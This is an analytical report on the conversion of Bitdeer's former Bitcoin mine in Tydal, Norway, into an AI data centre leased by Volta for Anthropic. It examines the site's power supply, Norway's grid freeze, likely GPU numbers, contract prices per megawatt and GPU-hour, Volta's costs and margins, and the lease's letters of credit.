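The halls that Volta is renting are in Ås, a village in the mountain municipality of Tydal, about 25 kilometres from the Swedish border. The campus is 200 metres from Nea, a large electricity substation, and was a Bitcoin mine until its owner, Bitdeer, began converting it for AI. Permit documents from the mining years show fairly well what Bitdeer started with. Much less is public about the chips, and the only reported count comes from a project that may or may not be Volta's.

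### The site's past as a Bitcoin mine

Tydal's municipal council adopted a zoning plan for the industrial area in June 2018, according to a licence application by Bitdeer's Norwegian subsidiary, Tydal Data Center (2024). That November a foreign customer dropped its plans for a data centre in Tydal after the parties behind the national budget agreed to charge crypto miners the full electricity tax. The contractor helping the customer said the tax had scared it away, according to Adresseavisen's *Dropper milliardinvestering i Tydal etter budsjettavtalen mellom KrF og regjeringen* (2018).

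Haakon Bryhni and Lars Naas founded the present company in 2021, and its first phase, of 40 megawatts, started up in August 2022. They sold the company to Bitdeer in 2024. Bryhni, who stayed on as chairman, told Viseth that he had to sell because the wealth tax on his share had grown to many times his salary as a professor.

A second phase was meant to add 140 megawatts in six new halls. In its application, the company estimated the cost at 247 million kroner (roughly $25 million), including cables, transformers and an administration building. The halls alone were 51.5 million kroner, about 5,000 kroner per square metre, which suggests fairly simple buildings. By contrast, Bitdeer still had about $500 million to spend on the AI conversion in August 2026.

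Bitdeer made the conversion sound easier when it announced the decision in November 2025. It told analysts that its Norwegian team had designed the site with AI in mind, and that the site already had liquid cooling and a sturdier electrical system than usual (Bitdeer, 2025). It expected the conversion to cost well below American and European benchmarks. It may still do so, since a new AI data centre is also very expensive, but the site clearly needed much more than new machines.

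### What AI racks need that mining machines do not

A Bitcoin miner can switch off its machines at any moment and lose only the Bitcoin they would have earned, but an AI data centre is much harder to interrupt. Nvidia's 2026 system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a liquid-cooled rack that joins 72 Rubin GPUs to work as one machine, and hundreds of racks may work together to train one model. If a few of them lose power, the whole training run may stop and have to restart from its last saved state.

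In March Bitdeer hired Data Center Installations (DCI), a Norwegian data-centre contractor that belongs to the Swedish group Sparc, to design and build the conversion (Bitdeer, 2026). DCI is following Nvidia's reference design, a blueprint for buildings that house Nvidia's systems, which makes it less likely that Volta will receive racks that the halls cannot power or cool.

The electrical layout that DCI inherited had some spare capacity. Eight sets of cables bring electricity from Nea at 22,000 volts, and transformers next to the halls lower it to 415 volts. Each set can carry 30 megawatts, so six are enough for the campus's 180. However, the cables arrive at two switch buildings. If each building takes four sets, the loss of one would leave 120 megawatts, less than the 133 that Volta's part alone can draw. A miner can tolerate that shortfall, but an AI tenant would normally want a second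 route for its power. Bitdeer did not say in its March release how much of the system DCI would duplicate.

Tydal is getting what Bryhni describes as the largest battery in the Nordic countries, which should be able to supply the full 180 megawatts. Viseth does not report for how long. A battery that lasts fifteen minutes would cover a short fault or allow an orderly shutdown, while one that lasts several hours could let the site run without the grid through an evening peak.

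The site will also have a high-voltage capacitor bank to smooth the GPUs' uneven demand for power. GPUs that train a model together tend to switch between calculating and exchanging results at the same time, so a whole hall's demand can rise and fall sharply within seconds, whereas demand from mining machines is much steadier.

Tydal should do well on cooling. Evertiq reported that the company is aiming for a power usage effectiveness of about 1.1, which is the ratio of all the power a data centre uses to the power that reaches its computers. Dividing the two published capacity figures, 133 and 121, also gives 1.10, so the claim follows from the design and is not separate evidence. Nobody can measure the real ratio until the halls have been running for a while, preferably through a summer. The target is believable for liquid-cooled machines in a cold place, and a new campus in Portugal that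 uses seawater for cooling has the same one.

Almost all of the electricity ends up as heat. The Norwegian state does not require data centres to reuse it, but Tydal Data Center has laid district-heating pipes to a nearby municipal plot. Bryhni hopes to see greenhouses or an Arctic char farm there, but these are still only ideas.

### The hydropower and the limits of the grid connection

Tydal Data Center advertises 100 percent renewable hydropower, but Bitdeer's Haris Basit told analysts in November 2025 that 18 hydropower generators and one wind farm feed the substation. The site draws on the whole Norwegian grid, where hydropower supplies about 90 percent of the electricity, according to Rystad Energy's *Norway Hits the Brakes on Its Data Center Boom*. The "100 percent" presumably refers to how the company buys its power. The electricity is very low in carbon either way.

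The Norwegian energy regulator, NVE (2025), licensed the expansion in March 2025 and recorded the connection terms that the regional grid company, Tensio, had agreed to. Once Tensio has upgraded its equipment, Tydal can draw 100 megawatts on ordinary terms and another 80 that Tensio may disconnect. Until the upgrade is complete, Tensio may disconnect the whole supply.

Even if Bitdeer always switched off its own 47 megawatts first, about a quarter of Volta's power (33 of 133 megawatts) would be power that the grid company can cut. The terms may have improved since March 2025, and the halls will not always draw their maximum, but the risk of cuts is probably an important reason for installing such a large battery. Bryhni calls the site a "breathing" data centre because it takes less from the grid when the grid is under strain. This is a service to the grid, as he says, but Tydal also accepted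 disconnection as a condition of getting 180 megawatts.

How much this matters depends on how often Tensio uses its right, and NVE gave no estimate. Long cuts during a cold winter would affect Anthropic, but a few short cuts a year that the battery can cover would not.

Cheap electricity is also less certain than it used to be. Rystad Energy expects Norway's net exports to fall from 14.3 terawatt-hours in 2027 to 4.1 in 2030 as demand grows, and it thinks winter prices in a dry year could reach about €290 per megawatt-hour. At that price, electricity for Volta's halls would cost about €28 million a month at full draw, more than the monthly rent. Volta could protect itself with a long-term power contract.

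### How many GPUs the halls will hold

A possible figure for the number of GPUs emerged in October. Penguin Solutions, an American company that builds and manages AI clusters, had disclosed a 36,000-GPU project in Norway, and Benzinga's *Penguin's Mystery 36,000-GPU Norway Deal* (2026) concluded that it "appears to be" Volta's project for Anthropic. Benzinga inferred the link to Volta and did not present it as confirmed.

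The inference can be tested against the power supply. If the GPUs are Rubins, 36,000 of them would fill exactly 500 NVL72 racks, and 121 megawatts of IT power would provide 242 kilowatts per rack.

For comparison, the cloud company Nscale (2026) has announced that it will install more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs for Microsoft at a campus in Sines, Portugal, under an agreement that includes a new 200-megawatt building there.

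| | Tydal, if Penguin's project is Volta's | Nscale's project in Sines |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPUs | 36,000 | 66,000 |
| NVL72 racks | 500 | about 917 |
| Power | 121 MW IT, 133 MW gross | 200 MW, type not stated |
| Power per rack | 242 kW IT, 266 kW gross | about 218 kW |

Tydal would have 11% more power per rack than Sines if Nscale's 200 megawatts are IT power, and 22% more if they are gross power. With the same power per rack as Sines, Volta's halls would hold between 40,000 and 44,000 GPUs. The comparison is rough because Nscale did not say that the new building will house all of the GPUs and nothing else.

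The 121 megawatts also have to run network switches, storage and ordinary servers, and designers leave a margin, which could easily explain a gap of this size. Volta might also want other equipment beside the GPU racks, which would use part of the same power. Nvidia, for example, now sells Vera Rubin together with Groq 3 LPX, which speeds up inference (the running of finished models). So 36,000 is a sensible number for Volta's halls, perhaps slightly low.

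The figure does not fit the rest of the campus. Bitdeer's own 47 megawatts would give each of the 500 racks only about 85 kilowatts, while the whole site's power would give each about 330. If Penguin's project is at Tydal, it is almost certainly in Volta's part.

But the site might be elsewhere in Norway. Microsoft, Nscale and CoreWeave all have or plan data centres there, according to TechRadar's *We want data centers in Norway*. Rystad Energy counts about 1.5 gigawatts of Norwegian capacity due in 2027 and 2028. Construction is visible for about half of it, mostly at one very large project, which alone would have room for several times 36,000 GPUs. The match in size therefore makes Benzinga's inference likely but doesn't prove it.

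Penguin's involvement would also make sense alongside Dell's, because Volta would have good reason to hire a specialist to connect 500 racks and keep them working. According to Viseth, Volta will own the machines, a point the August announcements left open.

If the number is right, each half of the capacity will consist of about 18,000 GPUs. Norwegian researchers currently use Olivia, a machine with 448 GPUs. Bryhni has given a million GPU-hours to the research centre Simula Met and the university NTNU, and plans to give away another million. He is taking these hours from the quarter of the campus that Bitdeer has kept. Volta's part could supply a million GPU-hours in about 28 hours.

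### Whether the chips and the halls will be ready

Bitdeer is due to hand over 60.5 IT megawatts on 31 December 2026 and another 60.5 on 31 March 2027. Both dates depend on the building work, and the racks then have to arrive on time.

Nvidia's production appears to be far enough along for the first halls at Tydal. In late July, Nvidia was increasing output of the Vera Rubin NVL72, and racks were already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*). A month later, Nvidia announced full production of the version with Groq 3 LPX (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference*). Volume supply therefore began in the summer of 2026, four or five months before the halls are due.

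The early racks went to much larger cloud companies, and Nscale does not expect to start installing its Rubins in Portugal until late 2027. Volta needs about 250 racks for the first half of Tydal alone. It has an advantage in getting them because Nvidia is one of its investors, and Bryhni told Digi.no that close cooperation with Nvidia had been important in winning the contract. There is no public sign of a delay in Volta's deliveries, but Volta has not published a delivery schedule to compare them with.

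The delivery schedule has already changed once. In March, Bitdeer expected DCI to deliver all 180 gross megawatts in December 2026. By August, only half of Volta's capacity was due that month, with the other half due three months later. Bitdeer had set aside the remaining 47 megawatts for its own AI cloud business, Digi.no reported. The change may have more to do with Volta's requests than with slow construction, since a tenant that receives its racks in batches has no reason to pay for every hall at once.

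The evidence of progress since August is positive but limited. According to The Block, Bitdeer's finance chief, Potter, said on 10 November that construction was on target, but he gave no percentage and mentioned no tests. Ten days later, Viseth wrote that several hundred people were working on the site, that the schedule was very tight and that operation was due to start at New Year.

Both accounts depend on people who work for the landlord. Rystad Energy's analysis is closer to an outside check. Data centres' power use in the NO3 price area, which covers central Norway, including Tydal, fell from late 2025 because one large site stopped mining ahead of its conversion. Rystad Energy does not name the site, but Tydal fits well because Bitdeer announced its conversion that November, and by the following summer Bryhni had told the local press that the mining machines were gone. Data centres'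 power use in the area is now rising again, which could be due to the first equipment starting up at Tydal or equally to other data centres.

The first handover will probably happen on time or no more than a few weeks late. Hundreds of people were on site six weeks before the deadline, so there was still a lot to do, and large electrical projects often slip during final testing. But Potter spoke to investors only seven weeks before the date, when a serious delay would have been hard to overlook.

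Anthropic may have to wait longer for its GPUs than the dates suggest. A hall is ready for handover when it has power and cooling. Volta then has to install the racks, connect them and test them as one system, which could take weeks or months unless it can start before the handover. Neither company has announced when Anthropic will get its first working GPUs.

### Norwegian rules and the November grid freeze

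The most serious known threat to the schedule came on 9 November, when Statnett, the state grid operator, stopped reserving capacity for new data centres. Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) gives 1 August 2027 as the latest end date for the pause, while Rystad Energy expects it to last at least until then.

Statnett also stopped approving the technical functions of new facilities while it writes requirements for how quickly a data centre's load may change and when it must stay connected during a disturbance. Projects with reserved capacity keep their place but still need approval before they connect. This was the danger for Tydal because, although the campus had been connected for years as a mine, its new equipment behaves quite differently.

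According to Viseth, a full stop could have put Tydal Data Center in breach of contract, which would have been very expensive, but after some hectic hours the company learned that it could start as planned. Sævold (2026) reports in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that only 6 of the 24 reservations due before 1 August may go ahead as normal, apparently including Tydal's. In *Forvirret av datasenter-frysen?*, Sævold (2026) quotes Bryhni calling the eight-month pause an eternity in the AI industry. Viseth's account concerns the start of operations and does not mention the second half of the capacity, which is due while the pause is still in force.

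The freeze also benefits a site that already has its power. Rystad Energy calculates that data centres have asked for about 34 gigawatts in Norway, while the whole country's peak demand is about 25. Only 0.8 gigawatts are connected. It would be hard for Volta to find another Norwegian site if it fell out with Bitdeer, or for a rival to build one nearby.

On the day of the freeze, the government also announced a licensing scheme for data centres. It wants to favour those that serve defence, the emergency services, health care and other essential functions. The digitalisation minister said Norway wanted data centres but could not have every type. In Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026), Reynir Johannesson of the trade association Norsk datasenterindustri warned that companies would build in other countries if the measures hit them badly.

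Such a scheme would not obviously favour a data centre for an American AI lab. TechRadar reports that projects that already have a connection, or approval for one, are unaffected, which should protect Tydal for now. Bryhni expects to meet many of the coming requirements because the site follows Statnett's newest technical requirements. The details of the scheme will matter more for any later expansion than for the halls Volta has leased.

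Before that, a new electronic communications act and a data centre regulation had already brought Norway's data centre industry under specific rules for the first time. Since 1 July 2026 the government has also been able to make grid companies prioritise a particular customer when national security requires it, according to the law firm CMS (2026). This could push ordinary commercial projects further back in the queue for grid capacity, but Tydal already has its capacity.

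Tydal Data Center's own permits look solid. The municipality has approved the buildings, and NVE granted the electrical licence without a public consultation because it expected only limited effects on the surroundings. It found little impact on reindeer herding, farming or forestry. The licence, NVE's *Anleggskonsesjon* (2025), lasts until March 2055, more than four years after Volta's lease ends, even with the extension. NVE may add conditions if strong public interests require it, and may withdraw the licence if the holder goes bankrupt.

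Local politicians are enthusiastic. Tydal has about 770 inhabitants, and councillor Jens Arne Kvello told Swedish television that a rural municipality normally has to offer subsidies to attract businesses, but here it was the other way round, Evertiq reported. The municipality expects more than 100 permanent jobs. Some of these already exist, since Tydal Data Center told Digi.no in August that it had around 50 employees and expected the total to reach 100, including the customers' own experts. It was also building 15 houses and had finished nine. The municipality and the company both have an interest in the project, so residents may not all share their enthusiasm, but the coverage mentions no organised local opposition. Objections to data centres in Norway have mostly concerned the national supply of power, and Tydal's 180 megawatts is about half of what the city of Trondheim uses, by Bryhni's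 own comparison.

Politicians have been much less friendly to crypto mining, the site's old business. Norway's parliament asked the government to study a ban, and the parties behind the 2026 budget asked for a proposal to stop new mining centres, according to a minister's letter to parliament. The licensing scheme would bar new mines and deny existing ones more grid capacity, and could restrict them further after a transition period. Bitdeer has already removed its mining machines from Tydal, so it probably could not count on returning to Bitcoin mining there if the AI project failed.

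## What the price works out to per megawatt and per chip-hour

Spread evenly over six years, $10 billion is $1.67 billion a year. Volta is leasing 121 IT megawatts at Tydal, so Anthropic would pay about $13.8 million a year per IT megawatt, or $12.5 million a year per gross megawatt.

A price per GPU-hour also depends on the number of chips. The best available figure is 36,000 GPUs, from a Norwegian project that is probably Volta's. Running continuously for six years, they would supply 1.89 billion GPU-hours, so $10 billion works out to about $5.28 per GPU-hour.

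These results assume that the $10 billion is everything Anthropic will pay, that all of it is for Tydal, and that Anthropic gets every GPU for the full six years. The number of GPUs is the least certain figure. It can be checked against Monarch, the West Virginia campus where Nscale is to supply Anthropic. Nscale's earlier plan with Microsoft put around 430,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in 1.35 gigawatts there, or about 319 per megawatt, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. At that density, Volta's halls would hold about 38,500 GPUs, fewer than the comparison with Sines suggested, and the price would be $4.93 per chip-hour.

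| Assumption | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 36,000 GPUs, all in use for six years | $5.28 |
| 30,000 GPUs | $6.34 |
| 40,000 GPUs | $4.75 |
| 44,000 GPUs | $4.32 |
| 36,000 GPUs, Anthropic uses 80% of the hours | $6.60 |
| 36,000 GPUs, Anthropic uses half of the hours | $10.56 |
| 36,000 GPUs, only $8 billion of the contract is for Tydal | $4.23 |

The rows on partial use apply only if Anthropic has to pay for hours it does not use. Anthropic will probably use most of its hours, since a lab that is short of compute can give spare GPUs to its researchers when customer demand is low. But machines break down, and large training runs lose time when they restart, so a useful hour will cost somewhat more than $5.28. The later handover of the second half would reduce Anthropic's GPU-hours by only about 2%, even if the six years began for all the GPUs when the first half opened.

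### Other contracts for computing power

Anthropic has reportedly signed two other six-year contracts for Nvidia GPUs for which the capacity in megawatts is known. In August it agreed to pay Nscale about $45 billion for around 460 megawatts at Monarch, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). The other contract is a $35 billion deal with the neocloud Lambda, which will use about 350 megawatts at a site in Texas. According to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal Connects Nvidia to Hut 8’s Texas AI Data*, the former Bitcoin miner Hut 8 builds the data centre and Nvidia reportedly leases it.

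| Contract | Capacity | Length | Total | Per megawatt a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta, Tydal | 121 IT MW | 6 years | $10 billion | $13.8 million |
| Nscale, Monarch | 460 MW, type not stated | 6 years | $45 billion | $16.3 million |
| Lambda, Texas | about 350 MW, apparently IT | 6 years | $35 billion | $16.7 million |
| Riot, Texas (no chips) | 191 IT MW | 20 years | $9.1 billion | $2.4 million |
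| Bitdeer's lease to Volta (no chips) | 121 IT MW | 16 years | $4.7 billion | $2.4 million |

Anthropic is paying Volta about 17% less per megawatt than it is paying Lambda. That comparison is fairly reliable because Lambda's 350 megawatts are close to the 352 IT megawatts in each of the Texas site's two phases. Volta's price is about 16% below Nscale's if Nscale's 460 megawatts are IT power. If they are gross power, Nscale's price should be compared with Volta's $12.5 million per gross megawatt, and the discount grows to 23%.

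The gap between Volta's price and Nscale's is smaller per GPU-hour than per megawatt. One of Monarch's three buildings would hold about 143,000 GPUs at the density Nscale planned with Microsoft, which makes Nscale's price about $5.97 per GPU-hour. Volta's is about 12% lower. Part of Nscale's higher price per megawatt probably pays for more chips in each megawatt.

The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Tydal should open well before Monarch, which is due in late 2027, and in a shortage GPUs available sooner ought to cost more. Cheap Norwegian electricity cannot account for the gap either, because at Bitdeer's average electricity price, power costs only about $0.4 million a year for each IT megawatt. Volta may have had to accept a lower price because it has no track record and Anthropic could go elsewhere.

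Nscale was not in an especially strong position, since Microsoft and Google had both passed on the capacity that Anthropic took, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). They may have had reasons unrelated to price, but it is hard to call $16.3 million an obvious bargain. Still, Anthropic was apparently willing to pay it again. In October it was discussing a second 460-megawatt building at Monarch for about another $45 billion, 杨 reported in *英伟达支持的Nscale IPO前景获提振* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

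Verdict reported that Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, through May 2029, for capacity in its Colossus and Colossus II clusters. Calculating a price per megawatt would require knowing how much of the two clusters Anthropic has and which chips that share includes.

### Why Riot's contract is so much cheaper

By the same arithmetic, the Bitcoin miner Riot's contract costs about a sixth as much per megawatt as Volta's. Riot Platforms (2026) announced a "Data Center Lease and Services Agreement" under which it will construct a building to the tenant's requirements. Riot did not name the tenant, describing it only as a leading frontier AI lab. The Paypers called the contract a "cloud computing deal", and other outlets listed it beside Volta's as if Anthropic were buying the same thing.

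The sum is also far too small to include modern chips. Filling 191 megawatts as densely as Tydal would take about 790 Vera Rubin racks, which would cost at least $6 billion by the estimates below. Riot would collect about $2.7 billion in the first six years if its tenant paid evenly. The tenant will therefore have to supply its own machines, or get someone else to, and pay for them separately.

Bitdeer's lease is the proper comparison for Riot's, and their prices are almost the same. Riot's contract averages about $199 a month per IT kilowatt over 20 years, and Bitdeer's $202 over 16.

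Hut 8 charges less than Bitdeer. Its two leases at the Texas site that Lambda will use are worth $19.6 billion over 15 years for 704 IT megawatts, or about $1.9 million per megawatt a year. Bitdeer's rent averages $2.4 million over its first 15 years. Some of the difference may come from which running costs each landlord covers, but a large company with an excellent credit rating can also negotiate a lower rent than a startup. On Hut 8's terms, Volta would save roughly $60 million a year.

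### What GPUs rent for by the hour

In late 2026, $5.28 was a low price for any recent Nvidia chip. On 1 October, Nebius, another neocloud, raised its on-demand prices to $8.50 per GPU-hour for the B200 and $9.50 for the B300. Both chips are from Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* puts the increases at around 20%. By 28 November, an index of implied rental prices listed the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Anthropic would pay about half that B300 price for a newer chip.

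Much of that discount would be normal for such a large and long commitment, which spares Volta the idle time and sales costs of hourly rental. List prices also overstate what people pay. For the H100, a much older Nvidia chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October. The $2.74 charged in actual deals was 22% lower.

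Paying in advance lowers the price further. In price lists that IntuitionLabs checked, Amazon's cloud charged $6.88 per hour for an H100 on demand in October but $5.97 for prepaid blocks. A six-year commitment is much longer than the market usually prices. For example, the contract data in EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) are for one-year and two-year terms.

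Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median on-demand price of $5.45 in November for the newest group of GPUs, which is close to Anthropic's price and seems to contradict all this. But that group includes the RTX 5090, a card made for gaming PCs, so its median is a poor guide to what a B300 costs, let alone a Rubin.

Anthropic's price looks good compared with hourly rental rates and somewhat better than the prices in its other contracts. The comparison with its other contracts is more useful, because hourly rental was never a realistic option for a purchase of this size.

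### What Volta will probably spend

The racks are by far the largest cost. Tom's Hardware reported that Morgan Stanley estimates big cloud companies will pay around $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, compared with about $4 million for its predecessor, the GB300. As PC Gamer points out, this is meant to be the buyer's price, not what Nvidia spends to build a rack. Bernstein, another bank, expects $9.1 million because memory prices are rising, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

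The banks' figures can be checked against Monarch, where Channel Insider reported an estimated $71 billion for the whole campus, including $47 billion for AI processors. Divided among 430,000 GPUs, the processor figure is about $109,000 each, or $7.9 million for the 72 in a rack. Nscale is buying about twelve times as many racks as Volta, though, and small buyers usually pay more. Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* uses purchase orders for GB300 racks and finds a price of about $5 million per rack, a quarter above Morgan Stanley's figure for the same machine. Each rack also needed several hundred thousand dollars of networking.

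The estimate below therefore uses $8.2 million to $10 million per rack, including networking and some storage, for 500 racks. The other assumptions are:

- **Rent.** Volta owes Bitdeer about $1.5 billion over the first six years.
- **Electricity.** Nobody has published Volta's power price. Central Norway has usually been one of the cheaper parts of the country, and $30 to $80 per megawatt-hour, including grid charges and tax, should cover most outcomes. The halls draw their full 133 megawatts all the time in this calculation, which overstates the bill a little.
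- **Operations.** Staff, repairs, insurance and bank fees come to $100 million to $220 million a year. This is mostly a guess, based on 2% to 4% of the equipment's price.
- **Interest.** Volta borrows 80% of the equipment's price and repays it evenly over six years, at 7% to 10%. Hut 8 pays 6.129% on debt for its Texas site, but its lenders have a building with a 15-year tenant as security. Volta's would have chips that age quickly, and a startup.

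| Cost over six years | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Racks, networking and storage | $4.1 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Rent | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Electricity | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operations, insurance and bank fees | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Interest | $0.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Total | $7.1 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Left from $10 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.4 billion |

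Volta's margin would then be between 4% and 29%, before head-office costs and tax. The lower half of the range seems more likely because Volta is a small buyer and memory has been getting more expensive, although Nvidia, which owns part of Volta, might give it a better price. The project's owners would do extremely well at the top of the range, but at the bottom they would earn roughly 10% a year, about the same as the lenders, while taking considerably more risk.

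The equipment total is about the right size. The Information reports that setting up one gigawatt of Nvidia-powered servers costs more than $50 billion, which works out to more than $6 billion for 121 megawatts. If The Information's figure includes the buildings, as Monarch's similar cost per gigawatt does, Volta's share of $4.1 billion to $5.0 billion plus Bitdeer's spending on the halls comes fairly close to that $6 billion.

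Neocloud margins reported in the press are often much higher than 29%. TechFeed reported that Nscale has shown investors illustrative figures of $18.1 billion in yearly revenue and $13.6 billion in adjusted profit, a 75% margin. Adjusted profit normally leaves out interest and the falling value of the chips. Without those costs, Volta's margin would be 66% to 77%, so the two companies' margins may not be very different. Both companies' figures are forecasts for contracts that have barely started. Nebius, which already has a large business, had adjusted earnings of $236.2 million on revenue of $582.3 million in the second quarter, a 41% margin.

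If Volta had promised 44,000 GPUs, Anthropic's price would fall to $4.32 per GPU-hour, but Volta would need 611 racks and its total costs would be about $8.2 billion to $11.3 billion. Volta could easily lose money at that size, which is a modest reason to think the real number is nearer 36,000 or 40,000.

### Who gains if the price of computing changes

Neither company has said the price is fixed, but lenders like predictable income, so a mostly fixed price is likely. At a fixed price, Anthropic would lose if computing got cheaper and gain if it got scarcer.

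*GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) describes a drop in H100 rental prices from $8 an hour to around $3. It also cites an index that shows a smaller fall, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, or 23% in nine months. A customer who had signed a six-year contract at the peak would have been locked into paying far more than the market rate.

There was a shortage of GPUs, and by April 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most observers had expected prices to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

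Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Andreessen Horowitz figures showing that by October, rental prices had risen 160% since January for the H200 and 120% for the B200. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in Volta and benefits if people believe GPUs hold their value, but the data come from another company, Ornn Data, and Nebius's price list is consistent with the increase. The exact percentages are less certain. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143% for the H200 from the same source, but Asianet Newsable uses that number for something else, so one of them has probably mixed up two measures. iXBT adds that H100 and B200 prices both fell about 23% early in the year before recovering, and such large changes within months make prices very hard to forecast over six years.

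Nebius now charges $9.50 an hour for a B300. If a Rubin GPU rents for the same price in 2027, six years of hourly rental would average less than the deal's $5.28 only if prices fell by about 24% every year. If customers actually pay 22% less than the list price, as they did for the H100, a fall of about 14% a year would be enough. Falls of that size are quite possible once the data centres under construction open, but with hourly rental Anthropic would have had no guaranteed supply in the meantime.

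An overpriced contract would hurt Anthropic less if the company kept growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year. At that pace, a fixed payment of $1.67 billion a year would shrink to a quarter of its original share of the compute budget after one year and a sixteenth after two. Such growth cannot last for six years, but a year or two of it would make Tydal a fairly small part of Anthropic's compute spending.

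Volta's position is different, because most of its costs are settled once it has bought the racks. As long as Anthropic pays, Volta earns the same even if rental prices double or halve. Its main price risk comes before the machines arrive. If it agreed a price with Anthropic before fixing one with its suppliers, a rise in the suppliers' price from Morgan Stanley's estimate to Bernstein's would cost it $650 million, more than the surplus in the high-cost case.

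The market price will matter to Volta again in early 2033, when Anthropic's six years end and Volta will still have the racks and owe at least four more years of rent. Accountants commonly write GPUs down to nothing over six years, but in practice the chips have lasted longer. Andreessen Horowitz found GPU rental prices 9% to 143% above what steady six-year depreciation would imply, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January.

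Old Rubins will be more expensive to keep than old A100s, however, because each takes up about 3.4 kilowatts of the halls' power, several times as much as an A100. Rent and electricity in the seventh year would be about $328 million, so even with every GPU rented out, Volta would need $1.04 per GPU-hour to cover those two bills. Sarı's median price for the oldest group of chips is now $1.06. If six-year-old Rubins fetch that in 2033, Volta would have almost nothing left for staff and repairs, and it might do better to replace the machines.

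## Who pays if the project is late or a party fails

Bitdeer is the only company in the chain with publicly known protection against another party's failure. It expects banks to issue letters of credit for about $1.3 billion to support Volta's obligations under the lease. Anthropic, Volta and Volta's lenders may well have protections in contracts that are not public.

### What the letters of credit would cover

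A letter of credit for a lease usually works like a guarantee that the landlord can cash quickly. If Volta's subsidiary missed a rent payment, Bitdeer would send the bank a demand with the documents the letter requires, often just a signed statement that the tenant has defaulted. The bank checks the documents and pays without investigating whether Volta had a good reason to withhold the rent. Volta and Bitdeer would have to argue about that afterwards. The bank recovers the money from Volta, or from anyone else who promised to reimburse it.

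The $1.3 billion equals the rent for the first five years and three months. It caps what the banks would pay, so Bitdeer might also be able to use it for later years. Volta will owe about $2.7 billion before it can end the lease after ten years, and the letters would cover roughly half of that.

They would also cover more than twice the $500 million that, as of August, Bitdeer still had to spend at Tydal. If Volta failed soon after the halls opened, Bitdeer might recover that spending from the banks and still be able to let the halls to another tenant. Whether it could recover the money depends on the wording of the letters, since some allow a landlord to claim only overdue rent, while others also cover damages for the rest of the lease.

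How long the letters last is just as important. Banks often issue them for a year at a time with automatic renewal, and landlords sometimes let the amount shrink as the tenant builds a record of paying. In its August release, Bitdeer gave the total but no expiry date or schedule of reductions.

### Whether the banks have issued them

On 4 August, Bitdeer described the letters as "anticipated" and subject to customary conditions. On its call with analysts six days later, it was still describing the types of banks it expected to issue them. There has been no known public confirmation since then that the banks have done so. Potter's remarks in November, as The Block quoted them, were about construction and the funding of AI capacity.

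Bitdeer can end the lease if Volta misses certain milestones for the letters, but Bitdeer has not published the dates. A landlord would normally want the letters before it hands over the first halls, so 31 December would be a natural deadline. Bitdeer had apparently not ended the lease by November, so Volta had probably met the milestones due by then or been given more time.

Bitdeer can credibly threaten to use this right because Norway's grid freeze has made halls with a power connection scarce, so it could probably find another tenant. Volta would have a customer and several billion dollars' worth of racks on order, but nowhere to put the racks. Bitdeer would still lose its first large AI tenant just as it finished the building.

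The letters are for Bitdeer's benefit, but it is less clear who would reimburse the banks. On the August call, Needham analyst John Todaro said that a chip maker or hyperscaler has often been involved in the guarantee when a neocloud serves a lab like Anthropic. Bitdeer replied that this was the first such structure with credit backing from someone else, and declined to discuss the alternatives it had considered. Raghuram and Xu also said that Volta had no backstop from Nvidia or a hyperscaler, but neither they nor Bitdeer named who provided the backing.

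Bitdeer may have meant the banks. The banks would still want security, because $1.3 billion is more than four times what Volta has raised from its own shareholders. The most likely sources of that security are Anthropic's payments under its contract, money from infrastructure investors, or cash set aside from the project's loans. The source matters to Bitdeer until it holds the letters, because weak security could make the banks delay or refuse to issue them. After that it would matter much less, since the banks would owe Bitdeer the money either way.

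J.P. Morgan was Volta's financial adviser on the lease, and three weeks later it was reportedly sounding out lenders about $5 billion of debt for the company. An adviser usually earns more if a deal closes, so the bank's involvement is only modest evidence that the deal is sound. Risking its own money through the letters would be much better evidence. However, Bitdeer wrote only that affiliates of J.P. Morgan and another large institution would arrange them, and banks that arrange a guarantee often pass part of the risk to others.

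### Whether Bitdeer can afford to finish the halls

The letters also affect the construction of the halls, because Bitdeer hopes to borrow against the lease. On the August call, Bitdeer argued that the credit support would make the rent easier to finance and help it get good loan terms. It planned a project-level loan that would pay for all the remaining work and leave a significant amount for other sites.

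A loan of that size is plausible. Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark, estimated that the lease would bring Bitdeer about $264 million a year after operating costs, The Block reported. Lenders could probably advance well over $500 million against that income because banks are backing the rent. Without the letters, lenders would be relying on a startup's subsidiary to pay, and would offer less or charge more.

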